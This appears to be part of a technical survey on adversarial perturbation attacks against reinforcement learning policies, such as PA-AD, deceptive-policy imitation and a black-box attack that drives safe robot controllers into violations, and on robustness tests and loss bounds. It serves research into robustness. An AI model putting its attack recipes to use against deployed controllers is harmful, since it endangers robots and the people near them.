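Images are much harder for the learned adversary. Against an Atari policy, it must choose a change for each of 28,224 pixel values at every step. Small random changes to so many values rarely alter the policy's action, so early in training the adversary gets the same reward for nearly every perturbation and has little to learn from.

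One remedy, which Russo and Proutiere proposed in 2021, is to reduce the image to a few features before training the adversary. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, object that extracting suitable features takes expert knowledge. Their own method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), relies on the fact that a false image affects the game only through the move it produces. It divides the attack between two components:

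- The **director** is a network trained by reinforcement learning. It looks at the true state and chooses a direction in which to shift the policy's action probabilities. The direction has one number for each possible move, and the numbers sum to zero because any probability that one move gains must come from the others.
- The **actor** needs no training. It uses gradients to search B(s) for an image that shifts the probabilities as far as possible in the chosen direction.

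The program shows this image to the policy and stores the director's choice with the negative of the resulting reward. Atari games have at most 18 moves, so the director chooses at most 18 numbers instead of 28,224. If the policy always takes its top-ranked move, the director only has to choose a target move, and the actor alters the image to give that move as large a lead over the rest as it can.

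This division works only if the actor is right to push as far as it can. Sun and colleagues prove that some worst-case adversary always lies on what they call the outermost boundary, the set of attainable policies that no permitted perturbation can push any further in the same direction. The Bellman equation shows why. For a given state, it minimises

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of move a when the attacks continue. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so if a small shift in some direction lowers it, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it more.

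Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the moves have values of 10, 9 and −5 under continued attack. Shifting 0.1 of probability from the first move to the third lowers the expected value by 1.5, and shifting 0.2 lowers it by 3. Shifting 0.2 from the first move to the second lowers it by only 0.2. The director therefore has to learn which direction does the most harm, but neither component has to learn how far to shift the probabilities.

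The long-run value need not change linearly with a torque, so for robots the director chooses a set of target torques and the actor searches for the false reading that brings the policy's output closest to them. The attack doesn't depend on extreme torques, because the director can also choose moderate ones.

Sun and colleagues tested the attacks on policies trained with DQN and with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The plain learned adversary and PA-AD trained for the same number of steps. The table also includes the attack of Huang and colleagues, which makes the policy less likely to choose its top-ranked action. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

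| Game and policy | Budget ε | No attack | Favourite move less likely | Plain learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | 20 | −13 |
| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 1,752 | 4 |

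The plain adversary is optimal in theory, but in every row it did less damage than an attack that doesn't plan. With much more training, it might have caught up. PA-AD reached the lowest possible score in Pong with a perturbation budget of about a twentieth of one brightness level. Its lead was sometimes small. On DQN Seaquest, PA-AD reduced the score to 2,304, while a version of the favourite-move attack with momentum reduced it to 2,337.

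Unlike the plain adversary, PA-AD needs the policy's gradients. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the weights could compute the perturbations on another network and transfer them, but they did not test this. On simulated robots, which have far fewer sensor readings than an Atari image has pixels, PA-AD still did more damage than the plain adversary in three of four tasks.

### Copying a policy that wants to fail

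Qiaoben and colleagues also separate planning from the search for perturbations. They treat an attack as a function that maps each true observation to a false one, and compare which functions different kinds of attack can produce. If the perturbation budget is large enough, attacks that steer the policy towards a chosen action can produce more of these functions than attacks that only push it away from its usual action, but the target actions are hard to choose.

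Their attack has two stages. In the first, they train a separate "deceptive" policy in the same environment to get the lowest possible return. This policy sees correct observations and may take any action. In the second stage, the attacker uses FGSM or PGD at each step to search for a false observation that brings the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to the deceptive policy's, as measured by KL divergence.

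The critic-guided and RS attacks assume that the victim will lose little, whereas the two-stage attack assumes that it will do about as badly as the deceptive policy. The second assumption is reasonable if the budget allows close imitation. With a smaller budget, the victim may copy only some of the deceptive policy's actions, and those actions can be harmless without the rest.

Qiaoben and colleagues bound the gap between the two policies' returns, but one term in the bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the imitation is nearly perfect. PA-AD has an advantage because its director trains under the budget and can learn which actions the victim will not take.

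Against DQN policies, the two-stage attack with 10 PGD steps cut the score from 9,402 to 14 in Qbert, from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders and from 2,252 to 7 in BeamRider. The best of the other attacks tested left scores of 158, 80 and 134. But the second stage needs a good search. With a single FGSM step, the two-stage attack left a score of 308 in BeamRider, a weaker result than the critic-guided attack's. Each of these scores is an average over only five episodes. The first stage took 1 million training steps for each deceptive policy, compared with 10 million for the DQN victims.

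### Choosing which readings to change

Newer attacks use reinforcement learning to control other parts of the perturbation. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues above), starts with a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The robot still reached the goal when they spread the perturbation evenly over its readings, but it ran into hazards and failed when they concentrated the same budget on the readings from in front.

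The STAR attack needs full access to the policy. It takes the direction of each change from the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. A learned mask then separates important readings from unimportant ones and gives the two groups different shares of ε. Reinforcement learning trains the mask to lower the victim's return over the episode. Entropy terms in the objective are meant to push the victim into a wider range of states.

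On two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, STAR cut the average reward per step by 33.9 and 45.4 per cent, compared with 28.4 and 38.2 per cent for the best competing attack. The competing attacks were all random noise or gradient attacks that don't plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether STAR is stronger than PA-AD or a plain learned adversary.

It is also unclear why the mask helps. STAR's formula caps each reading separately, so a smaller change to one reading does not allow a larger change to another. Perhaps FGSM would make some changes that hinder the longer plan, and the mask reduces them. The two theorems behind the design don't settle this, because both depend on the signed sum of the changes in the policy's action probabilities, which is always zero since the probabilities sum to 1 before and after the attack.

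### Using earlier perturbations

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier attacks fail to coordinate each perturbation with the ones before it. Its method, AAT, uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to process recent states, actions and perturbations. The transformer processes three stretches of history at once, covering 5, 10 and 20 steps.

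AAT learns from recorded attacks. Two value networks estimate each recorded perturbation's advantage A, which measures how much more damage it did than is typical in that situation. Large estimates are often wrong, so the method replaces A with A/(1 + λ|A|), which stays between −1/λ and 1/λ. A transformer learns to produce perturbations with a given advantage. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match. This takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 4 to 10 for FGSM.

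With full access to a PPO policy for Breakout, AAT cut the score from 427 to 7, while the best competing attack cut it to 34. In a black-box test, He and colleagues had the attacker train a substitute policy in the same environment and compute the perturbations on that. The score was then 20 under AAT and 48 under the best competitor. In Pong, they tested four policies under each of three defences, and AAT did the most damage in 8 of the 12 cases.

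In theory, memory shouldn't make the best attack stronger if the victim has no memory and the attacker sees the full state. AAT's use of history may make a good attack easier to learn, or supply information missing from a few video frames. The competing attacks may also have been undertrained. In these experiments, PA-AD did less damage than FGSM to the DQN policy for Breakout, but Sun and colleagues had found PA-AD stronger than the favourite-move attack in the same game.

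AAT also depends on training examples of effective attacks. He and colleagues trained it on 20,000 recorded episodes of Qbert in which FGSM had cut the score by more than 80 per cent. The trained AAT reduced a DQN policy's score from 17,891 to 237. When they trained it on episodes with random perturbations instead, the score fell only to 5,021. In Seaquest, AAT trained on random perturbations was almost useless.

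### Attacking from recordings

An attacker may have no access to the policy before the attack. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* instead uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator for the same task. It aims to make the controller break its safety limits, which the attacker has to infer.

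The attacker trains its own policy in the simulator, along with a scoring network that distinguishes the states this policy visits from those in the recordings. States unlike the recorded ones get high scores, which serve as a rough measure of danger. The policy learns to earn reward while avoiding high scores, and the attacker alternates between training the two networks. A third network, trained on the recordings, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.

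At each step of the attack, the attacker uses 25 small gradient steps to search for the false reading that would lead its own policy into the most dangerous next state, then sends that reading to the real controller. The search looks only one step ahead, so any longer-term planning has to come from the scoring network. The attacker must still be able to read and alter the live observations.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks with three budgets each. The attack caused more violations than random noise in 12 of the 15 cases, and more than attacks with access to the victim's own critics in 7. In a task where a car must stay within a corridor and under a speed limit, average violations rose from 0.1 to 257 per 300-step episode. In a driving simulator, violations rose from 0.01 to 12 per episode, while the return fell only from 257 to 247. Recordings of a different controller for the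 same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim.

The attack also forced a small physical robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise of the same size never did so in 5 runs. The policy receives 130 numbers that encode the robot's speed, its turning rate and a compressed camera image. The attacker changed those numbers inside the software and did not try to fool the camera.

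## What do local stability tests measure?

Local stability tests avoid the work of training an adversary. Most compare the policy's actions on slightly different observations, but some only measure how abruptly the actions change while the policy runs. The result depends on which observations the tester picks, how much the tester alters them, and whether the final figure is an average or a maximum.

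### Lipschitz constants

Most of these tests estimate a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep a function can be. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, give the standard definitions. A function f has a global Lipschitz constant K if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K · distance(x, y)

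A local Lipschitz constant K bounds the ratio of output change to input change only for pairs of inputs inside one neighbourhood, such as the perturbation set around a recorded observation. People usually quote the smallest such K, which is the largest ratio in that neighbourhood.

The two-reading policy used earlier, a = tanh(2s₁ − s₂), is steepest where the sum inside the tanh is 0. A tiny change of h in both readings can move the action by about 3h there, so the global Lipschitz constant is 3 in the ℓ∞ norm. Where the sum is 2, the tanh is nearly flat, and the local constant in a box of radius 0.1 is 0.375.

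A walking policy may need to react sharply to changes in its observations as a foot lands and hardly at all in mid-swing. Kwak and Hwang point out that no single Lipschitz constant suits every region, so training that forces a low global constant can rule out the best policy.

For a smooth policy with one action, the local constant is the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood. The right norm depends on how the tester measures perturbations. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) pairs a p-norm on the inputs with a q-norm on the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, so the tester adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in the FGSM calculation. For an ℓ2 budget, q is 2.

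### Random noise

The simplest test adds random noise to every observation while the policy runs. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A policy does well if its return stays close to its return without noise. Because the robot keeps moving during the trial, the return also reflects errors that build up over the episode, which a test of single actions does not measure.

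Its weakness is that random changes to many readings mostly cancel out. Suppose a policy adds up d readings with equal weights w, so that a = w(s₁ + … + s_d), and the budget is ε. An attacker pushes every reading the same way and shifts the action by

w · d · ε

Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a variance of ε²/3. The variances of independent readings add up, so the standard deviation of the action is

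w · ε · √(d/3)

The ratio of the first figure to the second is √(3d), so the worst perturbation moves the action about 7 times as far as the noise typically does for Walker2d (17 readings), 18 times as far for Ant (111 readings), 34 times as far for Humanoid (376 readings) and 291 times as far for an Atari policy (28,224 pixel values).

More trials barely help. With Ant's 111 readings, even half of the worst shift is nine standard deviations from the average, which no realistic number of draws would produce. This figure assumes equal weights, which is the extreme case. If the policy used only one reading, the worst shift would be √3, or about 1.7, standard deviations from the average, and a few dozen draws would come close to the worst perturbation.

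This calculation covers a single action and leaves out planning. Planning accounted for most of the gap between noise and learned adversaries in Li and colleagues' Walker2d experiment.

### Slopes at recorded observations

A tester can instead measure the policy's slope directly. The Jacobian is a table of rates that shows how fast each action changes with each reading, so Walker2d's has 6 rows and 17 columns. Software can compute it exactly from the network's weights. Without the weights, the tester can use central finite differences, which move one reading up and then down by a small step h:

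[π(s + h) − π(s − h)] / 2h

*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) measures how a policy that steers a simulated drone around moving obstacles responds to changes in its estimates of the drone's position and velocity. Panda changed these estimates by 0.005 to 0.4 metres (or metres per second), along one axis at a time, without moving the drone itself. Panda then divided each resulting change in action by the size of the perturbation, averaged the results over many sampled states, and compared them with finite-difference slopes computed with a step of 0.02.

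The slopes predicted the change in action well for small perturbations, but the error grew faster than the perturbation. The tanh policy has the same problem. At (0.2, 0.1), the absolute values of the slopes add up to 2.75, which predicts a change of 0.275 for a perturbation budget of 0.1. The true change is 0.291 in one direction and 0.246 in the other, so the slopes at one point do not bound the change in action nearby.

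Panda's averages show how the drone typically responds to an error on one axis. They could be low even if the drone responded strongly in a few states, or if errors on several axes together caused a large response. To estimate a worst case, a tester would take the largest value over the states and combine the columns of the Jacobian.

### CLEVER

CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the largest slope in a whole neighbourhood from a sample of points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it for classifiers, which score every class and pick the highest. If the winning class leads a rival by g(x₀) at the original input x₀, and that lead can change by at most L per unit of distance, the rival cannot overtake within a distance of g(x₀)/L. For example, if the lead is 2 and L is 5, the safe distance is 0.4.

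Nobody knows the true L for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random points within a distance R of the input, and compute the gradient norm of g at each.
2. Keep the largest norm in the batch, and repeat for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Divide g(x₀) by L, and lower the result to R if it is larger, because the samples give no information about points further away.

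*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation for a software library, defines the score for an untargeted attack as the smallest result over all rival classes. A higher score is better.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, under which the maxima of large random samples can follow only three families of distributions. The tester uses the fitted curve to extrapolate beyond the steepest point in the sample. Wood and Zhang applied the theory to Lipschitz constants in 1996, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that their method performed poorly on deep networks.

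A DQN policy has the same structure as a classifier, with actions in place of classes and Q-values in place of scores, so CLEVER applies to it directly. A policy that outputs torques has no classes, but a tester could still estimate the steepest slope of each torque in the same way and multiply it by ε to estimate the largest change in that torque. The estimate may be too low, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats Ian Goodfellow's objection that CLEVER gives only a statistical approximation of a lower bound.

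### Searching for the largest change

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) presents searches like MAD as a common substitute for minimising the return when part of the system is unknown or not differentiable. The MAD search can also serve as a test. The tester repeats it at many recorded observations, and the policy passes if the changes in its actions stay below a chosen tolerance.

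Dividing the largest change found by ε gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. For the tanh policy at (0.2, 0.1), a successful search gives 0.291/0.1 = 2.91. The local constant in that box is 3, slightly higher because it covers every pair of points in the box, whereas the search compares each point only with the centre. A search that stops at the smaller peak gives 2.46. A low result can therefore mean that the policy is flat near the point tested or that the search missed the largest change.

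For policies with discrete actions, a tester can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the chosen action. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* calls the size of this perturbation the robust radius.

### Smoothness over time

Roboticists often measure smoothness without altering any readings. They want to avoid jitter, which wears out motors and can make a robot unsafe. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's score is the average of ‖aₜ₋₁ − aₜ‖² over an episode, the squared change in action from one step to the next. Kwak and Hwang use a Fourier transform to split the sequence of actions into oscillations and compute

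Sm = (2 / (n·f_s)) · Σ Mᵢ fᵢ

where Mᵢ and fᵢ are the amplitude and frequency of oscillation i, n is the number of oscillations, and f_s is the number of actions per second. An oscillation at 50 cycles per second adds ten times as much to the score as one of the same amplitude at 5 cycles per second. Lower scores are better, but there is no natural pass mark because fast movements need fast changes in torque. In one comparison, Kwak and Hwang's fine-tuning lowered the score of a Hopper policy from 0.857 to 0.712.

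Kwak and Hwang distinguish this temporal smoothness from spatial smoothness, which concerns different observations that the policy might receive at the same moment. Only spatial smoothness limits the immediate effect of a false reading. Suppose the action changes ten times as much as the reading. If the reading changes by 0.001 per step, the action changes by only 0.01 per step, which looks smooth, but a false reading that is off by 0.05 would change the action by 0.5.

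### Where the test points come from

A tester who estimates slopes from recorded data can measure them only in the directions the data cover. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) recorded states and actions along simulated drone flights. They rescaled the data, paired each sample with a nearby one, and divided the difference in output by the distance between the two samples. They did this for the reward, the next state and the critic's Q-values, but the method would also work for a policy.

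One of their critics was trained with disturbed actions. Moving from normal observations to adversarial ones with a budget of 0.25 lowered its pair estimate from 6.05 to 5.58 but raised the 95th percentile of its gradient norm from 8.07 to 8.40. The critic therefore seemed flatter under attack by the first measure and steeper by the second. This may be because a pair shows the slope only along the line between its two points, while a gradient covers every direction.

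*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compares regression policies, which output an action directly, with flow policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Some researchers had suggested that flow policies do well because they can represent sharper changes in action. To test this at observations a robot could reach, Pan and colleagues started from recorded states, added small random changes to the action the robot carried out, and let the simulator produce slightly different next observations. They then measured how much the policy's output differed between these observations and averaged the result over 100 states.

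The flow policies had lower average constants in all five comparisons, for example 0.45 versus 0.90 on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. This is evidence against the suggestion. The method also works for camera images, because the simulator renders a valid image for each new state.

However, an attacker can show the policy an impossible observation, such as a knee angle and a knee velocity that never occur together. Walker2d has 6 torques and 17 readings, so changing the torques for one step can explore at most 6 of the 17 dimensions around the next observation. The test leaves out the rest, where the policy had little or no training data. Pan and colleagues found that regression policies had larger Lipschitz constants away from the training data. Their procedure is suited to measuring how a policy behaves in normal use, but it can understate how much an attacker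 could change the policy's action.

### Turning the test into a training penalty

L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint), which Kobayashi introduced in 2022, adds the local Lipschitz ratio to the training loss. For each recorded step from s to s′, the program picks a random probe point s̃ near s and penalises

difference between π(s) and π(s̃) / distance between s and s̃

The size of the neighbourhood depends on the robot's motion. If a knee angle changed by 0.03 radians and the torso height by 0.001 metres during the step, the probe can differ from s by up to those amounts. An earlier method, CAPS, draws its probes from the same bell curve around every state, which Kwak and Hwang say amounts to a global constraint.

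L2C2 did little smoothing in practice, and in 2026 Kobayashi and Yamanaka identified three faults in how it turned the ratio into a penalty:

- **Distance.** L2C2 draws a number between −1 and 1 for each reading and takes the largest absolute value as the distance. With 111 readings, this averages 0.99, so nearly every probe counts as far away and gets almost the smallest possible weight. The new version raises the distance to a power that grows with the number of readings. With their settings and 111 readings, a distance of 0.99 becomes about 0.37.
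- **Difference between policies.** The original used the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. Where the policy changed most sharply, the penalty was already near this ceiling and its gradient nearly vanished. The redesign uses a form of the KL divergence, which has no ceiling.
- **Averaging.** A Lipschitz constant is a maximum, but L2C2 minimised an average. The redesign uses T · ln Σ exp(ℓᵢ/T), where ℓᵢ is the weighted penalty for sample i and T is the average penalty in the batch. A sample with five times the average penalty then affects training about 55 times as strongly as an average one.

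Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the redesigned L2C2 on three simulated tasks with two training algorithms. It produced smoother actions than training without a penalty in all six cases, and higher returns in most of them, while the original L2C2 made almost no difference. A competing method, which penalises the gradient exactly at the recorded observation, caused jitter on a double pendulum when they added noise. They attribute this to the method's extremely small neighbourhood.

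The new penalty is closer to a worst case than the old one, but its probes are still random. When there are many readings, random probes can miss the steepest direction for the same reason that noise trials do.

### Smooth policies and stable systems

Control engineers use "stable" in a different sense. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes their aim as keeping a system close to a target state or making it converge there. Whether a robot does this depends on its dynamics as well as its policy, so a smooth policy can produce an unstable system.

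Suppose x is the distance from the target, and at each step

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + aₜ

Without any action, the distance grows by a fifth per step. The policy a = −kx counters this growth, and an attacker can shift the reading of x by up to 0.1.

| k | Largest change in action from a false reading | Distance after one step without an attack | Largest lasting displacement, starting from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
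| 0 | 0 | 1.2x | 0, but any existing error keeps growing |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.9x | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2x | 0.125 |

With k = 0, the policy is perfectly smooth and the system is unstable. With k = 0.3, the policy is less than a third as steep as with k = 1, so it would score as safer on a local test. But its corrections are weak, and a steady false reading pushes the system more than twice as far from the target as with k = 1.

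**Linearisation** tests whether small errors die out near an equilibrium, a state the system stays in unless disturbed. The engineer replaces the dynamics and the policy with straight-line approximations around that point. With k = 1, errors shrink to a fifth of their size at each step, so the equilibrium is stable.

A local stability test doesn't show how large an error the system can recover from. If the motor in the example cannot produce an action larger than 1, a system that starts at x = 4 moves to 3.8, then 3.56, and eventually returns to the target, but one that starts at 6 moves to 6.2, then 6.44, and never returns. The **region of attraction** is the set of starting states from which the system returns to the target, here everything between −5 and 5.

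A **Lyapunov function** V can prove that a set of states belongs to this region. V equals zero at the equilibrium, is positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves. In the example, x² decreases at every step from any non-zero x between −5 and 5. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train one network as the controller and another as V. A solver then checks the conditions throughout a bounded set of states, except in a small ball around the equilibrium. They use linearisation there because the solver is too conservative. If the conditions hold and all states with V below some level lie inside the checked set, those states belong to the region of attraction. The proof assumes that the controller receives the true state.

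A walking robot has no resting point to return to. **Lyapunov exponents** instead show whether two runs that start almost identically converge or drift apart. If δ₀ is a tiny initial difference in state and δₜ is the difference after t steps, the largest exponent is

λ = lim (1/t) · ln( ‖δₜ‖ / ‖δ₀‖ )

as δ₀ shrinks to zero and t grows without limit. In the example without the motor limit, λ is ln 0.2 = −1.61 for k = 1 and ln 1.2 = 0.18 for k = 0. When λ is positive, its reciprocal is the Lyapunov time, about 5.5 steps for k = 0. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

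A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as its state has dimensions. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) classes a system as stable if its largest exponent is negative. If the largest exponent is positive, the paper classes the system as chaotic when the exponents sum to a negative number and unstable when they sum to a positive one. In a chaotic system, nearby runs separate but stay within a bounded set of states.

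Young and Pugeault estimated the exponents of trained policies by shifting the starting state by 0.0001 in each dimension and tracking the differences for 1,000 steps. They rescaled the differences every 10 steps to keep them small. Policies trained with two common algorithms, SAC and TD3, were stable on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. On tasks with a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, every algorithm they tested produced chaotic motion. In one walking run, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps and a different total reward.

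A local stability test moves the robot's body once and then gives the policy correct sensor readings. A negative Lyapunov exponent therefore shows that the robot recovers from a tiny push, but not that it can handle false readings at every step. A positive exponent doesn't necessarily mean a low return, because a robot can walk well in many slightly different ways. *GIFT* (2026) used fine-tuning to cut the largest exponent of trained policies by a factor of about ten without changing their task performance.

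## What can be proved from local smoothness?

A proof that uses a bound on the change in a single action to bound lost return has to cover everything that follows from the changed action, including states the policy would never otherwise have reached. Researchers have proved such bounds on lost return, but in common settings they are so loose that they rule out no possible loss.

### From actions to value

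The proofs measure a change in action probabilities by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D(π, π′) = ½ Σₐ |π(a) − π′(a)|

The total variation distance between two policies runs from 0, when their action probabilities are identical, to 1, when they never choose the same action. If a false reading changes the probabilities of three actions from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the distance is 0.1.

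In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published this bound for a fixed policy π:

largest loss of value in any state ≤ α · max over s, max over ŝ in B(s), of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

The loss is the natural value minus the value under the worst adversary, and

α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R

where R is the largest reward in absolute size. α is the same for every policy, so only the distance D depends on how sharply the policy reacts to its readings.

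The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy, π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)), that runs in the ordinary environment with correct readings. A 2017 theorem by Achiam and colleagues bounds the difference in value between any two policies by the sum of two terms. The first is the reward lost because π′ acts differently in the states that π visits. The second is the reward lost because different actions lead to different states. This term has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² because a change at one step can affect all later steps. Each term is at most a constant times the largest D.

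The published α is slightly too small. The first term is an average over visited states, and the proof omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) that converts this average into a discounted total. Restoring the factor gives α = 2R/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, α is then 20,000R instead of 19,802R, which changes nothing in practice.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already reached a bound with the right constant by a shorter route. Let Δ be the largest loss of value in any state, D the largest distance and ‖V‖ the policy's largest natural value in absolute size. In one step, the changed probabilities cost at most 2DR in immediate reward. They also change which state comes next, which costs at most 2Dγ‖V‖. The attack then continues from the next state, where the loss is again at most Δ, discounted by γ. So

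Δ ≤ 2D(R + γ‖V‖) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ 2D(R + γ‖V‖) / (1 − γ)

‖V‖ is at most R/(1 − γ), and the bound equals 2DR/(1 − γ)² when ‖V‖ reaches that maximum. The bound is tighter for a policy with lower values. Russo and Proutiere also give a Lipschitz version. If D is at most L times the distance between two observations, a perturbation budget of ε keeps D at most Lε, so limiting the policy's steepness also limits the lost value.

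### What the bound is worth

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −R and R, every value lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can lower a value by more than 200R. The published bound reaches 200R at D = 200/19,802, or about 0.01, and gives no information for larger D. If rewards are never negative, an attack can lower a value by at most 100R, and the threshold drops to about 0.005.

For a policy that draws each torque from a bell curve, the distance depends on how far a false reading moves the curve's centre. If the centre moves by d and the standard deviation is σ, then

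D = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For small shifts this is about 0.4 d/σ, so D reaches 0.01 when the centre moves by only 2.5 per cent of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues' own formula for Gaussian policies gives twice this distance, because it leaves out the factor of ½ that the proof of their main theorem includes. Anyone who combines the two without adjusting gets a threshold of 1.3 per cent.

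The hand-worked policy a = tanh(2s₁ − s₂) far exceeds the limit. At the observation (0.2, 0.1), a perturbation within a budget of 0.1 can change its action by up to 0.291. If the program draws the action with a standard deviation of 0.3, D is 0.37, and the theorem's bound on the loss is about 7,400R, but the largest possible loss is 200R. The bound falls below 200R only when the budget is less than about 0.003.

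With several torques, d/σ becomes the square root of the sum of squares of the shifts, after each shift is divided by its own standard deviation. The KL divergence that the MAD attack maximises is half the square of this quantity. A tester can therefore run a MAD search to check whether the theorem is useful. If the search finds a KL divergence above about 0.0003 at any state, the bound is empty for that policy.

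Better algebra would not tighten the bound much. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a walker earns 1 per step until it falls. Without false readings it never falls, so its natural value is 100. If false readings give it a 1 per cent chance of choosing a fatal torque at each step, D is 0.01 and the value drops to 0.99/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Another policy with the same D might lose nothing, because the false readings only shift probability between two equally good torques. Since D is the same in both cases, any valid bound that uses only D, γ and the range of rewards must allow for the larger loss.

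For undiscounted totals over 1,000 steps, the same kind of argument gives a weaker bound, which is vacuous once D reaches about 0.002.

For policies that output a single action, the bound is empty whenever a perturbation changes the action at all, because the total variation distance between two different fixed actions is 1, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues get around this by adding Gaussian noise to the action and applying the theorem to the noisy policy. More noise makes D smaller, but the tanh policy, whose actions range from −1 to 1, would need noise with a standard deviation of about 11.5 to bring D below the threshold.

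This also weakens one of Russo and Proutiere's explanations. On a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, their learned attack cut performance by 30 per cent when the policy had discrete actions and by 13 per cent when it had continuous ones. They suggest that the continuous policies resisted better because they were smoother, and cite their bound in support. But those policies came from DDPG, which produces a single action for each observation, so the bound does not usefully apply to them, although smoothness may still be why they resisted better.

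### Smooth environments

Total variation treats torques of 0.31 and −1 as equally far from 0.30. If small changes in the action have only small effects on the environment, a proof can give a tighter bound by measuring how far the action moves.

Suppose that changing the action by a distance x never changes its long-run value Q by more than L_Q · x, and that no false reading moves the action by more than d. At each step of the attacked run, the policy then gives up at most L_Q · d compared with the action it would have chosen. Adding this up over the discounted future gives

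loss of value ≤ L_Q · d / (1 − γ)

With L_Q = 5, d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 5. The total variation bound would be vacuous for the same policy. The result also holds for teams, with the permitted losses summed over the agents whose readings the attacker changes. Total variation distances also add up, so four agents acting independently can reach a joint distance of 0.01 when each agent's action distribution shifts by only 0.0025.

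The result then depends on L_Q, which may be very large for a walking robot. In Walker2d, the episode ends if the torso drops below a set height. If a slight change in torque is enough to take the torso below that height, Q falls by the entire value of continuing to walk. The condition must also hold in the states that the attack reaches, including awkward poses that never occur in normal use. Estimating L_Q from a Robust Sarsa critic would be unreliable, because the critic's training deliberately flattens the regions where Q is steep.

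### Every state or the recorded ones

Zhang and colleagues' theorem takes a maximum over all states, but a tester has only the states that were recorded. A policy might hardly react to false readings at 10,000 recorded observations and still reverse its action in some pose that an attacker can steer it into. Their training penalty has the same gap because it replaces the maximum over all states with a sum over states sampled from the policy's runs.

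Their proof needs less than the theorem demands, though. Until the attack first changes an action, the attacked run is the same as a natural one, and after that the proof assumes the worst anyway. The average of D over the states that the unattacked policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily, can therefore replace the maximum:

loss of value ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · average D

Consider a deterministic policy that an attacker can fool in one natural state out of a thousand. Its maximum D is 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound, but its average D is 0.001, which limits the loss to 20R out of a possible 200R. Recorded runs are enough to estimate this average.

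The remaining difficulty is computing D. The bound requires an upper limit on the true distance at each state, but a MAD search gives only a lower limit, which is a distance the attacker can certainly reach.

### Certificates for single actions

Certification methods compute a range that must contain the network's output for every observation in the perturbation set. The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. For the tanh policy at (0.2, 0.1) with a budget of 0.1, s₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and s₂ between 0 and 0.2. The sum 2s₁ − s₂ therefore lies between 0 and 0.6, so the action lies between 0 and 0.537, the same range as before.

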